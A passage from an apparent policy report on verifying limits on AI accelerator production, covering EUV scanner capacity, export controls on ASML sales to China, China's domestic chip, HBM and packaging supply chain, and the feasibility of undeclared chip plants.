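At 20 exposures per wafer, one scanner's output is enough for almost 30,000 wafers. The register would list one scanner whether those wafers all carried dies the size of the B300's, which could supply nearly 600,000 accelerators, or carried around 15 million phone processors and no accelerator dies.

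Even the number of wafers is hard to work out. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 230 wafers an hour for its newest standard model and 160 for the previous one. Patel's figure is a third of the newest model's speed. The gap is plausible because older machines are slower and many layers need a longer exposure than the one manufacturers use to rate a machine. But an inspector who relied on the wrong figure could misjudge a plant's wafer output by a factor of three. Upgrading an older machine from 160 to 230 wafers an hour also raises its output by 44% without changing the number of scanners.

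World production in 2025 provides a rough check. Epoch AI's estimates add up to 1.42 million 3-nanometer wafers and 2.41 million 5-nanometer wafers. If a 3-nanometer wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a 5-nanometer wafer about 14, the total is 62 million exposures, which about 105 scanners could complete in a year at Patel's speed. Those are little more than a third of the scanners in existence. Memory, older logic processes, development work and slow machines presumably account for most of the rest, but a register would not show how much each accounts for.

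Memory takes a large and growing share of EUV capacity. Patel estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, which together require about 2 million EUV exposures. The 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million of these and the 5-nanometer wafers at most another 120,000, so memory takes nearly 40%. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports that memory makers have overtaken logic makers in ASML's orders. SK Hynix alone has ordered about $8 billion of EUV equipment for delivery by the end of 2027, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026). At Patel's prices, that would buy 20 to 27 scanners. SK Hynix will use some of them for HBM and others for memory in phones and ordinary servers.

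Scanner records could still support a count at the foundry. The total exposures at a plant should roughly equal the number of wafers it declares multiplied by the number of EUV layers each product needs. ASML's service data would let inspectors get the exposure total without relying on the foundry.

### How far accelerator output could grow without new scanners

Accelerators used roughly a tenth of the leading-edge wafers made in 2025. The table shows what would happen if they took a larger share of the same total.

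| Accelerators' share of wafers | Accelerator output compared with 2025 | Loss to all other products |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The same | None |
| 20% | 2 times | 11% |
| 30% | 3 times | 22% |
| 50% | 5 times | 44% |
| 75% | 7.5 times | 72% |

Accelerator output could double if all other wafer buyers gave up one wafer in nine, and accelerator designers could easily outbid them. A wafer of B300 dies costs less than $20,000 and supplies about 20 accelerators, which would sell for $600,000 at $30,000 each. Few wafers of phone processors could sell for close to that.

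In 2025, shortages of memory and packaging would have stopped such a shift almost at once. The four big American designers were using about 90% of HBM and 87% of CoWoS capacity, so their use could have grown by only 11% to 15%. But TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, enough to process 2.4 times as many wafers a year as in 2025, and to 260,000 a month in 2028, enough for almost five times as many.

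The spare capacity in logic is probably smaller now. If the 33 million H100-equivalents that designers are on course to ship in 2026 were all B300s, they would need about 660,000 wafers, or 15% of production at the late-2025 rate. In principle, AI chip output could still grow more than sixfold.

Patel disagrees that much capacity is left to shift. Phone and PC makers used to take most of the industry's output, and Patel argues that they have already given up about as much as they can. Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer, and Patel's interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have around 70% or more of 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

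Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Nvidia also makes general-purpose processors and networking chips at 3 nanometers, and Epoch AI's estimate of a tenth excludes them. The 3-nanometer process accounted for only 37% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Designers of the newest accelerators could well run out of 3-nanometer wafers while plenty of 5-nanometer wafers were going into other products. They could then use those wafers to make more chips like the B300, which would be less efficient but still very powerful.

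TSMC can also add 3-nanometer capacity. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who says TSMC is converting some 28-nanometer lines in Taiwan. Those lines have no EUV scanners, so converting them does depend on ASML. The same analyst expected TSMC to get 38 of the 88 EUV scanners ASML would make in 2027, fewer than the roughly 45 it wanted.

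### How long a halt in sales would take to matter

If ASML stopped selling EUV scanners on January 1, 2027, sales of accelerators would be unaffected until about the end of that year. A machine that arrived just before the halt might need six months of installation and testing. Its first wafers would then spend three or four months on the production line, and the accelerators made from them would go on sale about 10 weeks later.

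Even then, designers could take wafers from other products. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four big designers used 2.2 times as many leading-edge wafers in 2025 as in 2024. If accelerators took 15% of a fixed supply in 2026 and their wafer use then doubled every year, they would need 30% in 2027, 60% in 2028 and 120% in 2029. A halt would probably start to slow accelerator output in 2028, as other customers competed harder for the remaining wafers, and stop its growth by 2029. The delay is therefore about two years, and field upgrades could extend it.

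A partial limit would take even longer to have an effect. Sales of 65 machines a year add about a fifth to the 300 or so already in place. If governments cut sales by half, the number of machines would still grow by about a tenth in the first year. The limit would not reduce current production either, since existing machines would keep running for many years.

Patel expects EUV scanners to become the main limit on AI computing power in 2028 or 2029 even without an agreement, because demand is growing fast. If that is right, limiting scanners would be a poor way to cap accelerators, because the limit would be too loose to matter at first and would later restrict the supply of advanced chips for every use, including AI. Phone and computer makers would probably suffer first, since they can pay less for a wafer.

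Limiting EUV scanners would be more useful as a backup to a production cap. A country can build a packaging line fairly quickly, but it can't quickly get EUV scanners that nobody has made. With a cap already in force, allowing new scanners only as replacements or for approved plants would limit how much spare capacity any country could build up.

### Seven years of restrictions

Governments can deny a buyer a scanner just by stopping ASML from shipping it. The Netherlands has direct authority over ASML, and the United States has influence, partly because ASML makes the light source in San Diego and another major component in Connecticut.

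The restrictions on China began with EUV and later spread to the best DUV machines. These are immersion scanners, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. A chipmaker can expose the same layer several times on an immersion scanner to get some of the detail EUV provides in one exposure.

| Date | Government | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Let ASML's license to ship an EUV scanner to China lapse, after American pressure |
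| October 2022 | United States | Required licenses for American equipment going to advanced Chinese plants, and for Americans who service those plants |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Required licenses for newer immersion scanners |
| November 2023 | United States | Extended its controls to two older immersion models going to advanced Chinese plants |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Took over licensing of those two models |
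| December 2024 | United States | Restricted more foreign-made equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Required licenses for more measuring and inspection equipment |

The EUV restriction applies to foreign companies' plants in China as well as to Chinese companies. In 2021, American officials reportedly objected when SK Hynix wanted to put EUV scanners in its memory plant in Wuxi. An agreement should also restrict scanners by location rather than by owner, because a government could seize a foreign company's scanners in its territory.

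The restrictions on older machines are looser. In late 2025, ASML could still sell one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, to Chinese customers, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

Limits on service could affect machines that are already in China. American citizens have needed a license to support advanced Chinese plants since 2022, but ASML can send engineers of other nationalities. In 2024 the Dutch government reportedly considered not renewing some of ASML's licenses to provide service and spare parts in China. Withholding service would reduce output more in the short run than banning new sales, but it would give Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to repair the machines themselves.

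A pending American bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, aims to align allies' equipment controls. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* counts it among the political barriers that pose the biggest challenge to ASML's growth, and describes the Dutch government and the EU as caught between China and the United States. The December 2024 exemption gave the Dutch some room to set their own rules, which they may not want to lose.

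### What the restrictions achieved

The EUV restriction has worked as intended. No commercial chip plant in China is known to have received an EUV scanner since 2019, whereas smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of accelerators into the country. An EUV scanner is too large to smuggle easily and nearly useless without ASML's help. The restriction also costs ASML little now, because its other customers want more scanners than it can make.

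The effect of the EUV restriction on China's AI is harder to measure. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, partly because Chinese foundries have to make accelerators without EUV, which takes more steps and costs more. But Huawei also lost access to foreign HBM and to TSMC, which has plenty of EUV scanners and could otherwise have made its dies. The three restrictions reinforce one another, so the whole gap can't be attributed to lithography.

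The DUV restrictions have been less effective, partly because governments introduced them slowly. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this equipment was for making older kinds of chips, but some buyers were probably stocking up before the rules tightened, as they did with HBM. Tom's Hardware also cites reports that Chinese companies are upgrading older DUV machines through the gray market. A scanner that arrived in 2024 could still be printing wafers in the late 2030s, so a one-year delay in restricting sales can add to China's chip production for more than a decade.

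### Should governments keep toolmaking concentrated?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett argues that governments should protect the present concentration of the chip supply chain. If many countries could make advanced chips, inspectors would have to watch far more plants, and a single country that refused inspections could supply others.

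Barnett considers the loss of the ability to track chip production difficult to reverse. It would also make other problems worse. For example, the spread of untracked chips would make advances in distributed training more dangerous, and governments would have less reason to accept inspections if they doubted the inspections could work. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would guard against this with fairly little sacrifice. At a minimum, Barnett would allow such equipment only into countries likely to comply with a future verification system.

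That test is difficult to apply to China. An agreement would need China more than almost any other country, but nobody knows whether China would comply. Treating it as unlikely to comply also gives it a reason to build its own machines, a problem that Barnett doesn't discuss. If Chinese chipmakers can't buy from ASML, a Chinese toolmaker has guaranteed customers even for an inferior machine, and a strong claim on state money. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV scanner. Production versions would not appear in ASML's delivery records or need its engineers, so a policy meant to keep chipmaking easy to monitor could eventually make monitoring harder.

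The restriction does give China more incentive to build its own EUV machine, but the effect is probably smaller than this objection implies. China adopted its Made in China 2025 program, which included self-sufficiency in chips, four years before the Netherlands blocked the export of the EUV scanner. It would very likely have worked on lithography anyway, though with less urgency. Progress is also slow even with plenty of money. ASML had a prototype in 2006 but reached high-volume production only around 2019, with help from specialized suppliers in several countries. Chinese officials reportedly hope to make working chips on their machine between 2028 and 2030. If they succeed, the restriction will have delayed China's use of EUV by about a decade, which is a long time in AI.

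Denial therefore gives governments time, which is most useful if they use it to negotiate. They could, for example, offer to sell China a limited number of scanners for inspected plants if it joins an agreement. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to consent to such a sale. The risk is that China could keep the scanners if it left the agreement. Without ASML's parts and engineers, however, their output would probably start to fall within months, while a Chinese-made scanner could keep running. The offer will also become less attractive as China's own machines improve, so the United States and the Netherlands would get the most in return by making it before those machines can make chips in volume.

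## China's own supply chain and undeclared plants

China is building its own AI chip supply chain, with foundries, memory makers, packaging companies and designers, separate from the one dominated by TSMC, ASML and the three big HBM makers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the home market. China's output is still small by world standards, but an agreement would have to deal with Chinese plants whether or not China joined it.

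### Making logic dies without EUV

China's largest foundry, SMIC, has no EUV scanners, so it prints its finest layers on immersion DUV machines. One exposure can print lines about 80 nanometers apart, which is too coarse for an advanced chip. Engineers coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and etch away the original line. The remaining film forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Doing this twice brings the spacing down to about 20 nanometers. Each round adds cost and increases the number of dies ruined by small alignment errors.

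*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts the practical limit of this approach at 7 nanometers. SMIC began shipping 7-nanometer chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. The limit is mostly economic, since SMIC was already running a slightly denser process for Huawei by 2024, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), which also reports rumors of poor yields on large dies.

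SMIC can't make enough of these wafers. In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that its manufacturing capacity was a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants for 7- and 14-nanometer chips. Huawei is also building a network of plants. Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, enough to make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

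Most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon scanners. Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. A Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion scanners, which chip plants are now testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, China would need 36 years to replace those 180 imports. Output will surely rise, but Low and colleagues don't expect Chinese scanners to make 7-nanometer chips on a large commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Until then, ASML's delivery and service records should give inspectors a good first list of China's advanced plants.

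### Memory is the tightest stage

No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). The closest is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company had sent samples of HBM3E, the type in the B300, to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of December. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips are usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in testing.

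If a wafer holds 500 memory dies and 20% to 30% of them end up in working twelve-die stacks, it supplies 8 to 12 stacks. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to produce 653,000 two-die 910Cs in 2025. Giving that many accelerators eight stacks each would take 5.2 million stacks. To make them in a year, CXMT would need 35,000 to 52,000 wafers a month at its current yields, but only about 15,000 at SK Hynix's yields. Designers could reduce the number of wafers needed by using fewer stacks per accelerator, since an HBM3E stack holds more data than a stack of the older memory in the 910C.

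CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter, so it could convert a lot of ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM if the government accepted the waste. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could start in 2027.

HBM supply probably limits China's AI chip output more than SMIC's wafer capacity does at the moment. Reuters reported in October that Chinese designers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase output and were paying several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%. If CXMT's yields improve during 2027, the shortage could ease within a year or two, and SMIC's capacity would then become the main limit.

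Downing notes that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. The memory could come from stacks that Chinese companies bought before the American controls, from smugglers, or from a Chinese plant that hasn't announced its production. An inspector would need to know which, because a plant could keep producing memory after a stockpile ran out.

### Packaging and design

Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor can join logic dies and HBM. It is hard to establish how many accelerators they package, but the packaging capacity China needs is modest. If the 805,000 accelerators that SemiAnalysis expected from Huawei in 2025 were each as large as a B300, they would take about 4,300 packaging wafers a month at a 98% yield. That is 3% of the packaging capacity TSMC plans to have at the end of 2026. Even with much worse yields, packaging is unlikely to hold China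 back as much as memory or logic does.

Chip design is the strongest part of China's supply chain. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply couldn't keep up.

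Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company couldn't meet demand even within China, as the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also cut the largest planned cluster of its new chips from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts blamed shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM, but the cut is weaker evidence of a shortage than Xu's admission, because Huawei could have had engineering reasons too and smaller clusters don't necessarily mean fewer chips.

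### The EUV prototype

The Chinese EUV scanner that Reuters reported in December 2025 is in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML employees finished it in early 2025, according to Envisioning's *Domestic Chip Lithography Prototype*. James reported that it had made no chips by August 2026.

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them for high-volume manufacturing. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable scanner within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought the announcements might be meant partly to persuade the United States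 that its restrictions were pointless.

Forecasts differ mainly because they describe different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | First working chips | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | First working chips | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | A viable machine | After about 2036 |
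| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |

Low and colleagues base their forecast on ASML, which took 13 years to get from its first EUV machine to commercial production. Adding 13 years to 2025 gives 2038. China could move faster because it knows which approach worked and has generous state support. But ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, so copying the overall design would not be enough. The late 2030s is a reasonable central guess for commercial use.

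The parties to an agreement might have to worry sooner, because a government could run a scanner that no company would find profitable. If a scanner's speed falls in proportion to its light, one with a 15-watt source could process about 4.5 wafers an hour, compared with 75 on a typical ASML machine. Running 90% of the time, the 15-watt scanner could finish about 2,500 wafers a year on a 5-nanometer process, enough for roughly 50,000 accelerators like the B300. A Chinese prototype would almost certainly break down often and run far less than that, but even a poor scanner could make a significant number of chips.

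### How well outsiders can count Chinese chips

Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it makes, so analysts infer the number from equipment purchases, supplier gossip and guesses about yield. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of its 2025 output differed by 50%. The US Commerce Department's estimate was lower than both, at about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's.

Some of the disagreement may come from whether analysts count accelerators or logic dies. SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 accelerators corresponds to about 1.46 million logic dies, because most of the accelerators are 910Cs, which have two dies each. Counting dies would therefore give a number 81% higher for the same output.

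SemiAnalysis's own view of Huawei's chip supply has changed a lot. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers from TSMC, which they considered few compared with what SMIC was making for it. SemiAnalysis later estimated that TSMC had supplied enough dies to cover nearly all of Huawei's shipments, so SMIC had probably contributed much less than Patel and colleagues thought.

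A 50% error in an estimate of Huawei's output would equal only about 1.5% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025, so it would hardly affect a world total. But if China agreed to limit its own production, outside estimates couldn't show whether it was complying.

### When two buildings are one factory

It can also be hard to define what counts as one plant. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. They argue that this makes the buildings one factory, but American rules treated them as two. One was on the US trade blacklist because it made advanced chips, while the other could import much of the same equipment because it officially made older ones.

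The bridge doesn't prove that SMIC used the second building's machines for advanced chips, but outsiders can't rule it out. Patel and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Huawei's network, where an unlisted company was building a clean room across the street from a blacklisted foundry.

This would also distort a production count if inspectors watched only the advanced building. A wafer could enter it halfway through production, receive its finest layers and leave before anyone had tested its dies. The building's records would accurately show few wafer starts and few finished dies. To count properly, inspectors would have to treat all buildings that can exchange wafers as one site and put their readers at its outer boundary.

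A physical link is too narrow a test on its own, since a truck can also carry sealed wafers across a street. Nearby plants under common control should probably count as one site even if they have different legal owners. The agreement should also define advanced plants by what their equipment can do. Patel and colleagues describe how CXMT escaped a US restriction without changing its manufacturing process when officials changed how they measured the spacing of memory cells. CXMT also renamed the process using a larger number of nanometers.

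Patel and colleagues conclude that export rules should treat all Chinese chip plants as interchangeable, because a company can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it anywhere. The equivalent in an international agreement would be a register of individual machines, with inspectors checking where each one is.

### If China joins

If China joined the agreement, its foundries, memory plants and packaging lines would need the same inspections as those in Taiwan and South Korea. SMIC, CXMT, Huawei's network and the packaging companies would probably add at least ten sites and perhaps twenty. Foreign companies' plants in China would also need inspections. Downing lists Samsung and SK Hynix among the country's memory producers.

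Inspectors could manage ten or twenty more sites. A more serious problem is that comparing reports between stages would be less reliable. China could eventually have every stage under its own authority, and Huawei has ties to companies at most of them, so the counts could be falsified along the whole chain without another government's help. Inspectors in China would therefore need to rely more on permanent instruments and unannounced visits, and less on comparing records.

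SMIC's yields would be another weak point. At TSMC, inspectors could compare one customer's yield with many others on the same process. This check would be less reliable at SMIC, where low yields are normal. If SMIC made 10,000 wafers with 80 large dies each and reported a yield of 30% when the true figure was 50%, it could hide 160,000 good dies.

China would have its own reason to object, because inspectors who recorded every machine would also learn which foreign equipment Chinese companies had obtained despite export controls, and who had supplied it. The United States could use that information to tighten the controls. China might insist that the inspectorate withhold equipment records from national governments, or that members not punish purchases made before the agreement began. Without such a promise, Chinese companies would have a strong incentive to hide machines from the start.

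### If China stays out

If China didn't join the agreement, inspectors could record the chips, memory and equipment that members exported to it, but they would have to estimate the rest from satellite images and leaks. Governments could still block exports to China, but they couldn't verify or cap its production.

How much Huawei's output matters depends on how strictly the agreement limits everyone else. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei ships about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is under 2% of what the main designers are on course to ship in 2026. If members cut their output to a tenth of that 2026 level, Huawei's would equal 16% of theirs. If Huawei then doubled its output every year, it would overtake them in less than three years. Shortages of HBM and wafers may prevent such rapid growth, but members would have to judge whether they will from estimates that can be wrong by half.

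China could also sell accelerators to other countries that stayed out. This is unlikely soon, given Xu's statement about unmet demand at home, but it would be a concern if production caught up.

Governments could respond by tightening export controls. Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that if the United States blocked sales and service for all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese plants would be severely handicapped or even unable to operate within six months. That estimate may be too optimistic now, since Chinese companies have had two more years to store spare parts and develop replacements. The policy would also anger the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose sales, and give China even less reason to join later.

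### Could a secret plant make accelerators?

Inspectors at declared plants can't see undeclared ones, so the agreement also depends on how hard it is to build a plant in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret foundry for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and expect it to remain so for the next few years.

Suppose a government wanted 100,000 accelerators a year, each with two large 7-nanometer dies and eight HBM stacks. The table assumes yields of 80% for packaging and 50% for logic, and CXMT's current yields for memory. The power figures are rough guesses.

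| | Foundry | HBM plant | Packaging line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts needed in a year | 250,000 good dies | 1 million stacks | 125,000 packages started |
| Wafers a month | 520 | 6,700 to 10,000 | 650 |
| Building | Clean room with a full set of tools | Large memory plant | Part of an electronics factory |
| Power | A few megawatts | 10 megawatts or more | About 1 megawatt |
| Hardest tools to get | Immersion scanners | Scanners and stacking equipment | Precision bonding machines |
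| Scarcest staff | Engineers who have run a 7-nanometer process | Engineers with HBM experience | Engineers who have run a process like CoWoS |
| Supplies that could reveal it | Photomasks and light-sensitive chemicals | The same, plus far more blank wafers | Logic dies, HBM and substrates |

A secret foundry would be surprisingly small. A 7-nanometer wafer made without EUV needs about 80 exposures, so 6,250 wafers a year would need 500,000. A single immersion scanner exposing 100 wafers an hour could do that in about 5,000 hours, which is less than seven months. But a foundry can't shrink in proportion to its output, because it needs at least one of nearly every kind of machine for etching, coating, cleaning and measuring. That probably means more than a hundred machines and several hundred skilled people. Complexity is therefore a better argument against a secret foundry than size.

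Few engineers outside SMIC and Huawei's network have made such chips in China, so colleagues might notice if a large group left. New plants also tend to spend years improving their yields, and a secret plant would have to do this without openly asking its equipment suppliers for help.

The HBM plant would be the hardest to hide. It would process at least 13 times as many wafers as the foundry, mainly because each accelerator needs 96 memory dies. A government would more likely take the memory dies from a declared plant, record them as ordinary DRAM or scrap, and hide only the line that stacks them. It could also use hoarded HBM stacks or design an accelerator without HBM. Inspectors would do better to track ordinary DRAM wafers than to search for a secret memory plant.

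**The packaging line** would be the easiest to hide, but it is useless without dies and memory.

Secrecy may be less of an obstacle to building an undeclared plant than it seems. The Shenzhen team finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, but Reuters did not report it until that December. China evidently kept a large and difficult engineering project out of the press for most of a year, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A production plant would be harder to conceal because it needs regular deliveries and has to run for years.

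A secret foundry would be more plausible if China made its own scanners, because its builders would not need to divert a machine that appears in ASML's records. A second plant would be easier to staff quietly as more Chinese engineers learn to make advanced chips. A government could also choose an older process, such as 14 or 28 nanometers, which is easier to run. But the chips would be slower and use more power, so the data center running them would be larger and easier to find.

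Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret foundries would also become feasible eventually, as dangerous projects came to need fewer chips. They argue that such a plant would still be larger and easier to detect than the data center using its chips, so the search for hidden data centers would fail first. That is probably true of a standalone plant, but a hidden line inside or beside a declared plant would be harder to detect because the declared plant already explains the power use, deliveries and arriving engineers. SMIC's linked buildings show how easily such an arrangement could arise.

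Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and immersion scanners are the obvious place to start. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of the immersion scanner market at 98.7%, and ASML knows where it delivered each machine. Inspectors could visit every immersion scanner in China within a year. A single missing machine would be a serious warning, because one is enough for a small foundry.
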